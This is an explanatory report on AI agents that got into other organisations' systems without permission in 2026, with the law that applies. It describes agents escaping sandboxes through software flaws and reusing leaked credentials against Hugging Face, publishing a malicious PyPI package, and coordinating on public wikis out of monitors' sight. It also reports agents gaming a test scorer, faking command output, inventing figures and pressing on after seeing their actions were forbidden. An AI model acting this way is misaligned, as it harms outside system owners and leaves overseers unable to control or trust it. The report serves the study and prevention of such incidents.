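# AI systems that reach outside a company's network without permission, and the law, permissions and audits that apply to them

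## What does permission mean for an AI system that uses other people's computers?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or an account with an online service, so it can take actions as well as produce text. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that train large AI models, got into computers, accounts and websites without the owners' permission. Neither company intended this. Whether such access is unlawful, who is responsible for it and how to prevent it all depend on who can give an agent permission to use a computer and what that permission covers.

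### Agents, sandboxes and evaluations

An AI agent receives a goal and chooses its steps along the way, whereas ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". This autonomy makes agents useful, but it also means that nobody can list an agent's actions beforehand and approve them one by one. An agent can do only what its tools allow, and people sometimes give it too much access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive tool access among the causes of accidents, and mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer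 that altered the system until the computer no longer worked.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Developers use sandboxes for evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, often before its release. A common exercise in cybersecurity evaluations is "capture the flag", in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a piece of secret information. Testers often switch off the filters that would block hacking in a public product, because the filters would hide the ability they want to measure. Switching them off also makes a containment failure more dangerous, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concedes that the practice is safe only if the environment contains the model.

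### Authentication and authorisation

Computers generally control access with credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens accepted as proof of identity or permission. Authentication means checking who or what is making a request, and NIST defines it as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". Authorisation is permission to use the system, but engineers also use the word for the technical check of that permission.

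A system can authenticate a user, confirming who they are, without properly checking what they are authorised to do. *AI Safety* (2026), a survey of recent incidents, describes a gym's booking system that accepted an agent's request to cancel another customer's reservation without checking whose reservation it was. The gym had not given customers permission to cancel each other's bookings, even though its system accepted the request.

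A valid password shows only that the requester has it, since anyone who steals or finds it will pass the same check as its owner. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, makes a similar distinction for tools, between what an agent can invoke and what it is allowed to do. For example, a browser that can fill in a login form gives an agent the ability to log in but doesn't determine whose login it may use.

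### The developer, the user and the system owner

Three parties can each allow an agent something, and discussions of agents easily run their permissions together.

The developer's permission is what the company running the agent allows it to do, set through network settings, the choice of tools and written instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are allowed. When an outside body runs the test, it sets most of these limits itself.

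A user's permission covers what the agent may do on the user's behalf, which is called delegation. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a website would need to verify, before relying on that delegation, that the visitor is an agent, acts for a particular person, and has been given the permissions it is using.

The system owner is the person or organisation entitled to decide who may use a computer, account or website. The owner can give permission expressly, by contract or by issuing an account, or implicitly, by publishing a page for anyone to read.

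Developers and users can pass on only the permission they have, so neither can give an agent the system owner's permission. OpenAI can let an agent into its own network, but not into that of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents broke into. A customer can let an agent read her own bank statements, but not her neighbour's. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), even when a user has an account on a platform, the agent only exercises her right to enter and gains no independent right.

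People disagree about how far a user's right to use a service extends to her AI agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, much as she may choose her own browser. One objection is that services may already stop customers from lending an account to a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, while the agent would not have. This reply mainly addresses lost sales, and they accept that server load, fraud and other people's privacy could be grounds for keeping agents out.

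The Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, has recently moved some way towards the user's side. Amazon had won an order against Perplexity, whose AI tool shops on Amazon for its users. The court vacated that order in August 2026, holding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in breach of computer-hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court treated the user as the one who accesses the site. The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). When a customer sends an agent, the site owner's objection may therefore carry less legal weight than owners had hoped. But the shoppers in that case were people Amazon was happy to serve, whereas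 nobody with a right to enter Hugging Face's production database sent OpenAI's agents into it.

### The limits of a permission

Permission to use a computer usually has limits, which together are called the permission's scope. They concern which system may be used, what may be done with it, for what purpose and when.

Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to one recipient, Alice. The assistant may read the records on the company's own machine, but sending them to an outside analysis service would need separate permission, because it involves a different system and because transmitting a record is a different action from reading it. Time also matters, since someone may withdraw approval while the finished message is waiting in a queue. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the clearest statement of the role of purpose, holding that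 a delegation should define who acts for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. Purpose is also the hardest limit for a machine to check, since two identical requests can serve different ends.

Zhou and Zhang put the general rule in a short formula. Let *G* be the set of permissions that the agent currently has, and let *A*(*π*) be the set that a plan *π* requires. The agent should choose a plan for which

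*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*,

meaning that every permission the plan needs is already among those it has. Several plans may reach the same goal and need very different permissions. If none of the adequate plans fits inside *G*, the agent can ask for more permission, offer a smaller result or seek clarification.

Credentials are often less specific than the permission behind them. In the report example, the user allows one summary to go to Alice, and the software turns this into a token that means "may send mail". The mail server then accepts a message to Bob because the token allows it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) finds the same weakness in real incidents involving coding agents, where developers' credentials allowed far more than the task required, and for far longer.

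### An invented example: the password on the forum

Suppose a user asks an agent which evenings a village hall is free in March. The developer allows the agent to read public web pages. The hall's committee publishes a calendar, but the page for March is blank, and the full bookings can only be seen after logging in. While searching, the agent comes across an old forum post in which the hall's treasurer, a stranger to the user, pasted his password by mistake. The agent logs in with it, reads the bookings and gives the right answer.

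| Step | Developer's permission | User's permission | System owner's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the public calendar | Exists: the page is public | Exists: the user asked for this | Exists: the committee invites anyone to read it |
| Read the forum post | Exists: the page is public | Exists: it is part of the search | Exists, from the forum's owner, for reading |
| Log in as the treasurer | Missing: it covers public pages only | Missing: the user has no account to lend | Missing: the committee gave this login to the treasurer |
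| Read the private bookings | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The login works because the password is genuine, but the agent doesn't have permission to use it. Finding the password gave the agent information, not authority. Zhou and Zhang draw this distinction for anything an agent reads while working. Getting the correct answer doesn't make the login permissible, because an agent can complete a task successfully by means that nobody allowed.

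If the developer had allowed every kind of login and the user had written "use any password you can find", their columns in the table would change, but the committee's would not. The agent would still lack permission to access the bookings. Only the committee, or someone it had authorized to decide, could grant that permission, for instance by providing a guest login that shows the March bookings and expires after a week.

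A real case closely resembles this example. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents that were allowed on the web found exposed access keys and reused them to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The harm was probably slight, since the figures were already public and the researchers who found the activity did not call it a hack of a private database, but the keys belonged to other people.

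Controlled tests give some idea of how often agents use credentials that belong to someone else. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model simulate what came next. The agent had to submit code, its own credential failed, and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports a higher rate under different conditions. Agents with restricted accounts came across an administrator's credential in 106 trials and used it in 24, all of them runs of two small models. In 18 of the 24, the agent was attempting a change that its own account could not make. These agents were looking for a way around a refusal, which is about as clear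 a limit as a computer can set.

### Four ways an agent ends up outside

The simplest way for an agent to get outside a network is through a connection left open by mistake. Someone configures a test machine wrongly, or two organisations misunderstand each other about its internet connection, and the agent finds that the connection works. This happened in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, where the prompt told the model that it had no internet access. That statement described the environment but didn't forbid internet access, so when it proved false, the model had no instruction against using the connection. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead.

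An agent can also get out by exploiting a flaw in the software that is supposed to contain it. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models escaped through a zero-day, a flaw previously unknown to the software's maker, in the one service that linked their sandbox to outside software packages. By putting the models behind that barrier, OpenAI had refused them permission to leave.

An agent can use someone else's credential to get into their account. OpenAI found that during the same incident its models had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four services. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two. Such credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* cites a count of 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public pages of the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025.

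The last way is for an agent to use a permitted channel for an unpermitted purpose, which requires no mistake in the network, flaw or borrowed password. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs went beyond the scope of the test, and one of them invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox.

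One incident can combine several of these routes. OpenAI's models got out through a flaw and then entered Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials. Leaving and entering are best considered separately because they require permission from different people. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox exceeds what its developer allowed, even if it reaches no other system. Entering a stranger's account requires the system owner's permission, which the developer can't grant by deliberately connecting the agent to the internet.

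### Public infrastructure

Some of the systems that agents reached are open to the public. Public infrastructure here means services that are open to everyone or that everyone relies on, whether governments, companies or volunteers run them. Examples are registries where programmers download software, code-hosting sites such as GitHub, and wikis. The owners let the public use these services, so an agent that opens an account or edits a page may pass every technical check. The limits on what it may do are in the terms of service, moderators' decisions and robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks automated visitors to avoid certain pages, though they can ignore it.

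It can be hard for an outsider to tell what a site's owner permits. One German wiki, like Wikipedia, lets anyone edit it. Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there, using the pages to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Someone who knew only that the wiki was open to edits might have concluded that its owner allowed this. That conclusion was no longer reasonable after moderators began deleting the pages in June, but one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page.

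Whether an AI system has permission can depend as much on how many requests it makes as on what it requests. Nolan describes agents requesting a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Any visitor may open that page, but that does not mean the university had agreed to traffic on that scale.

An agent that uses an open service can also affect people who never dealt with the agent. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model registered with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI lets anyone publish, but it cannot consent on behalf of the owners of those systems. Technical standards so far offer little help with outside agents. Booth and colleagues limit NIST's first project to agents inside an enterprise and leave outside agents from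 untrusted sources for possible later work.

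## What happened when AI systems reached outside their developers' networks in 2026?

Between July and September 2026 the public learned that AI models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' computers, and that OpenAI agents had filled a dormant German wiki with messages to one another. Some of the agents had instructions that wrongly described where they were, while others had been told their limits accurately and went past them.

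### Hugging Face, July

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called the flag. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks.

The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents had no direct internet access, only an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model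 that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual cybersecurity filters.

On 8 July, agents turned the package service into a message board. Over the following days, they reached the internet through flaws in that service, then entered Hugging Face using credentials people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the board up to 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

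Most of the agents OpenAI launched took no part in the attack, but this is weak evidence of restraint because most of them never found the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and took full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account and put copies of some private data, part of it encrypted, in public areas of the site. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the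 proposal was closed without being merged into Hugging Face's software.

Customers of other companies were affected too. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used a customer's account at a storage service, which OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1, to hold stolen credentials and files. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched much of the attack from there. Modal says its own platform stayed secure.

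Many of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, ending the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

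Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the breach. OpenAI's agents later took administrator control of one of its own research clusters on 19 July, though that intrusion stayed inside the company's network.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, and before they attacked Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any ExploitGym task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and searched Hugging Face for clues to how it worked.

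They were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the computed flag on the first day, so the intrusion gained the agents nothing, even on the test they were trying to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues examined the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents (an agent could have several motives). These figures are rough because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do the classifying and did not have time to check its work closely.

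The test pushed agents towards cheating. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to end up on the board the longer OpenAI allowed them to work on a task.

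The agents looked for another route because their task was impossible, but many recognised that hacking Hugging Face was forbidden. This appears in their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the hack was part of its assignment.

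Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using its stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, even though that agent had itself found the stolen credentials.

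No agent alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it, and did not look for one. Others treated the message board as the authority to consult, although the agents posting there had no authority to give permission. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

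Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 20% of the sample showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% faked the output of some commands, in small and rather obvious tests. The attempts were aimed at the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents hiding their actions from people, though their search may have missed subtler attempts.

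### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents, the earliest from April, involving six of the runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but many of the runs may not have had an open connection, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would break into a real system if it had the chance.

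All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for developers. The prompt stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, was in a simulation, and incorrectly stated that it had no internet access. It did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Claude used the open internet connection to get into real systems by basic means such as weak passwords.

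The most serious incident occurred because Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a fictional company's new programmers that called for a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. Registering required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not require one. Fifteen systems ran the package during the hour it was online, including a security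 company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the security company's systems, although it had not targeted that company when it published the package.

In the remaining incident, an unnamed research model could not reach its fictional target. It instead scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application, obtaining credentials in the process.

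The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it never stopped. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed the possibility because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and because it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that they were staged. It did not reconsider, even when strangers' machines began installing the package. The research model noticed that the computer it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

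Anthropic notes that the research model was the newest of the three and that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also cautions against relying on this, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different exercises and saw different evidence. A cloud account that plainly belongs to someone else is a stronger clue than an unfamiliar security certificate, so the research model may have behaved better because its evidence was clearer.

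### Meta and other developers

Meta became the third large developer to disclose such a case, as Osmonbekov reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026). The model was again taking a cybersecurity test run by Irregular. Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model changed the company's internal systems. Neither article names the company.

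The Anthropic and Meta cases both happened in Irregular's test environments. A shared weakness in how developers and contractors set up such tests therefore plausibly contributed to both, but it cannot explain the case of OpenAI's agents, which attacked from an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

There may well be more cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. But METR was counting misbehaviour by agents, a broader category than breaking into someone else's computer.

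### DSEwiki and other public sites, May to September

In May 2026, OpenAI agents doing web research against a time limit began using DSEwiki, the German wiki already mentioned, as a message board to pass each other answers. The wiki is for programmers and had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

Unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, these agents were meant to have web access. Business Today (2026) reports that the access was read-only and that a flaw in the wiki let them write as well. Anyone can edit the wiki, so the clearest breach was of the developer's permission, at least until a moderator started deleting the agents' pages.

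Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents started posting collections of links on DSEwiki on 24 May, after making test edits on another wiki on 11 May. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. The agents responded to the moderator's deletion of pages in alphabetical order by making backup copies with titles beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

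Published totals for the wiki differ, partly because they count different things:

- More than 15,000 edits by agents over roughly two months, in Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. An edit is one saved change to a page.
- Nearly 17,000 edits identified as the work of agents, and about 18,000 posts, in ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.
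- 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves, in Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

A single edit can contain several messages, which may be why there are more posts than edits. Six weeks is roughly the time from the first links on DSEwiki to the last edits in July, but two months is closer if the count starts with the test edits on the other wiki. The 3,700 names are not a count of agents, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

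At first, only circumstantial evidence linked the agents to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the identified edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how other volunteers then searched for more and found new sites well beyond DSEwiki. Nolan put the number at 12 or more by 9 September. Agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times from May to July, posting links that other agents could use for their tasks. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The agents mentioned in the previous section, which took FBI crime figures with other people's access keys, also exposed one of those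 keys. They made repeated requests to Vanderbilt University's site, and the key ended up in a log that anyone could read. Researchers believe OpenAI built these agents too, but the attribution is less certain than for DSEwiki.

On 17 September, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour under a new voluntary scheme. At least two involve outside systems, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model looking for earnings figures for a Californian county used exposed credentials without authorisation, still failed to find the figures, and made them up. In the other, agents were told to use only files on their own computers. They could not reach each other's files, so they uploaded them to public websites. Nobody appears to have lost much in either case, but as in the much larger Hugging Face attack, the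 agents got past an obstacle by using a stranger's credentials or a public site.

### Operational failure or misaligned models?

Developers disagree about what went wrong. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that connects a model to its tools and tests. On this reading, people built a faulty test and the models followed its instructions. Meta's spokesperson likewise attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as quoted in Willison (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, experts at IBM, which sells security services to businesses, extend this reading to all three developers. They describe models pursuing assigned goals under unusual conditions, and reject the idea that machines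 spontaneously decided to attack.

OpenAI takes the other view of its own case and calls the conduct misaligned. It identifies four patterns behind the attack:

- reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication between agents
- the adoption of goals from other agents

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that the company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

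OpenAI's best evidence comes from training, before the July test. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed beyond their permitted environment more and more often. If the model learned this behaviour before it encountered ExploitGym, a badly designed test cannot fully explain it.

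After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In some preliminary trials, the tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. This gives the operational reading some support, because the same models would probably have behaved much better in a normal setting. But the instructions in July already told the agents to use only the intended flaw. A model that keeps to its limits only under one kind of prompt still has a problem, even if the developer knows how to suppress it.

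The two readings partly answer different questions. A misconfigured connection explains how an agent could get out, but does little to explain why it continued once it knew where it was. The cases differ in how much the agent knew about what it was permitted to do.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents had accurate instructions, recognised that they were breaking them and carried on, so misalignment is the better description. OpenAI's containment failures made the attack possible, but they did not mislead the agents about what was allowed. The wiki case looks similar because agents with permission to read found a way to write, and OpenAI also calls it misalignment. The label is of some use to OpenAI in that case, since the company argued that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

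Anthropic's incidents are more mixed than its summary suggests. The false statement about internet access explains well how all six runs began, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had said clearly which systems were in scope. That is a reasonable guess about the research model, which stopped when it learned the truth, although even that model went further than Anthropic would have liked. The guess is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which learned the truth in four runs and continued in all of them. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic itself says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

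Meta's case can't be classified with any confidence because the company has explained how its model got online, but not whether the model could tell that the system it broke into was real.

### The cases compared

| Case | Task | Permission given | How access spread | Systems touched | Taken or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Exploit a specified flaw in a test program | That flaw only; no direct internet access; no contact between agents | Software flaws and exposed credentials | Hugging Face; customers of Modal and of a storage service | Code run on 41 production machines; four private repositories, credentials and some private data taken |
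| Anthropic: company with the same name, Opus 4.7 | Capture the flag | No limits on where to look; prompt wrongly said there was no internet | Open connection, then basic attacks | A real company | Credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of live data |
| Anthropic: PyPI package, Mythos 5 | Capture the flag | Same | Open connection, then a malicious package | PyPI; 15 systems that ran the package | Package public for about an hour; a security company's credentials taken and used |
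| Anthropic: scan of about 9,000 targets, research model | Capture the flag | Same | Open connection, then basic attacks | One company's application | Credentials taken; model stopped on its own |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Cybersecurity test | No internet access intended | Open connection, then a software flaw | An unnamed company | Internal systems changed, according to Mann's source |
| OpenAI: DSEwiki, May to July | Timed web research | Reading the web only | A flaw in the wiki | A public wiki | Over 15,000 edits |
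| Probably OpenAI: at least 12 further sites | Web research, including crime and cancer statistics | Web access | Exposed keys and openly writable pages | FBI statistics site, a chemistry wiki, text-sharing sites, Vanderbilt University | Public data taken with other people's keys; messages posted; one key exposed |
| OpenAI: two of the September reports | Finding earnings figures; work on local files | No authority to use the credentials; local files only | Exposed credentials; public upload sites | Unnamed outside services | Figures invented after a failed search; files placed on public sites |

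## When is an AI system's access to another organisation's computer unlawful?

Entering someone else's computer without permission is a crime in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and none of their laws makes an exception for AI agents. Legislators wrote these laws with human intruders in mind, so a court has to decide whether anyone "accessed" the computer, which person or company did, and whether the system's owner allowed it. The answers differ between countries, especially for systems the owner never locked. Most of the offences also require intent, which is harder to establish when no employee chose the target. As of August 2026, no court had ruled on how the main American statute applies to the most advanced AI models, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

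### The American statute

The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The Act protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly every machine on the internet. The government can prosecute violations, and victims can sue but must usually show at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

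Congress did not define "without authorization", but courts generally apply it to outsiders who have no permission to use the computer. Under the statutory definition, a person "exceeds authorized access" by entering a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information there that they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues point out that the order expressly mentions using AI agents to take data unlawfully. The order makes prosecution more likely but does not change the definition of the offence.

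### Gates, public pages and borrowed logins

The Supreme Court narrowed "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had access to the database, whatever his purpose in using it. It called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer, and the same applies to particular areas inside it, such as files, folders or databases. The majority feared that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

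Suppose a shop lets an agent read its customer database to answer complaints, and the agent uses the database to compile a marketing list instead. The agent has broken its instructions, but the CFAA probably does not apply because the agent was allowed to access the database. If the agent then opens payroll files that its account cannot normally reach, it has exceeded its authorised access under the CFAA.

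In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court left open the major question of whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised, or whether a contract or written policy can do so too.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, applied the same image of gates to public web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). The analytics company hiQ copied members' public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and tried to block it. The court reasoned that a computer serving pages to everyone has no gates to raise or lower, so copying those pages is probably not access "without authorization", even after the owner objects. The ruling was preliminary and covered only pages that anyone could see without an account. It did not make scraping safe in general, because a lower court later found that hiQ had breached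 LinkedIn's user agreement.

The owner's refusal matters much more when access requires a login. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together a person's social media accounts. Facebook's users gave Power their logins, and Power used them to send promotional messages to the users' friends. Facebook sent a letter ordering Power to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power's access after the letter was unauthorised, even though the users still agreed to it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) draws the general rule that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users shared their credentials voluntarily.

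The court compared this to borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The borrower needs the friend's permission to take the jewellery and the bank's permission to enter the vault. If he arrives with a shotgun, the bank can throw him out even if the friend has given permission. The same judgment holds that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, which protects ordinary visitors.

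An older case covers people who use an open service in a way its owner never meant. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across American university and military computers, partly through flaws in a mail program and a service for looking up users. Morris had permission to use some computers on the network, and both services accepted messages from outside. An appeals court still upheld his conviction in 1991, because he had not used either service for anything related to its intended function. The reasoning fits part of the attack on Hugging Face well. The site invites people to upload datasets, but OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to run their own code on the machines that process those datasets.

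### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeal ruling on AI agents under the CFAA arose from shopping on Amazon with the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. A user can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it through her own account. The Assistant takes screenshots on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Her browser then exchanges data with Amazon.

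Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that bypassed it within 24 hours. Amazon sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

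Amazon's case was close to Facebook's against Power Ventures. The Assistant entered password-protected accounts after Amazon had refused permission, and Perplexity would not add a line of text to the agent's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In the October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that this concealment interfered with its management of security risks, and that Perplexity claimed broad rights in its terms to collect customers' passwords while disclaiming responsibility for data security. In court, Amazon added that Perplexity's servers directed what the Assistant did inside the accounts. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, supported Amazon, arguing that a bot that gets past a login by misidentifying itself has not obtained authorisation.

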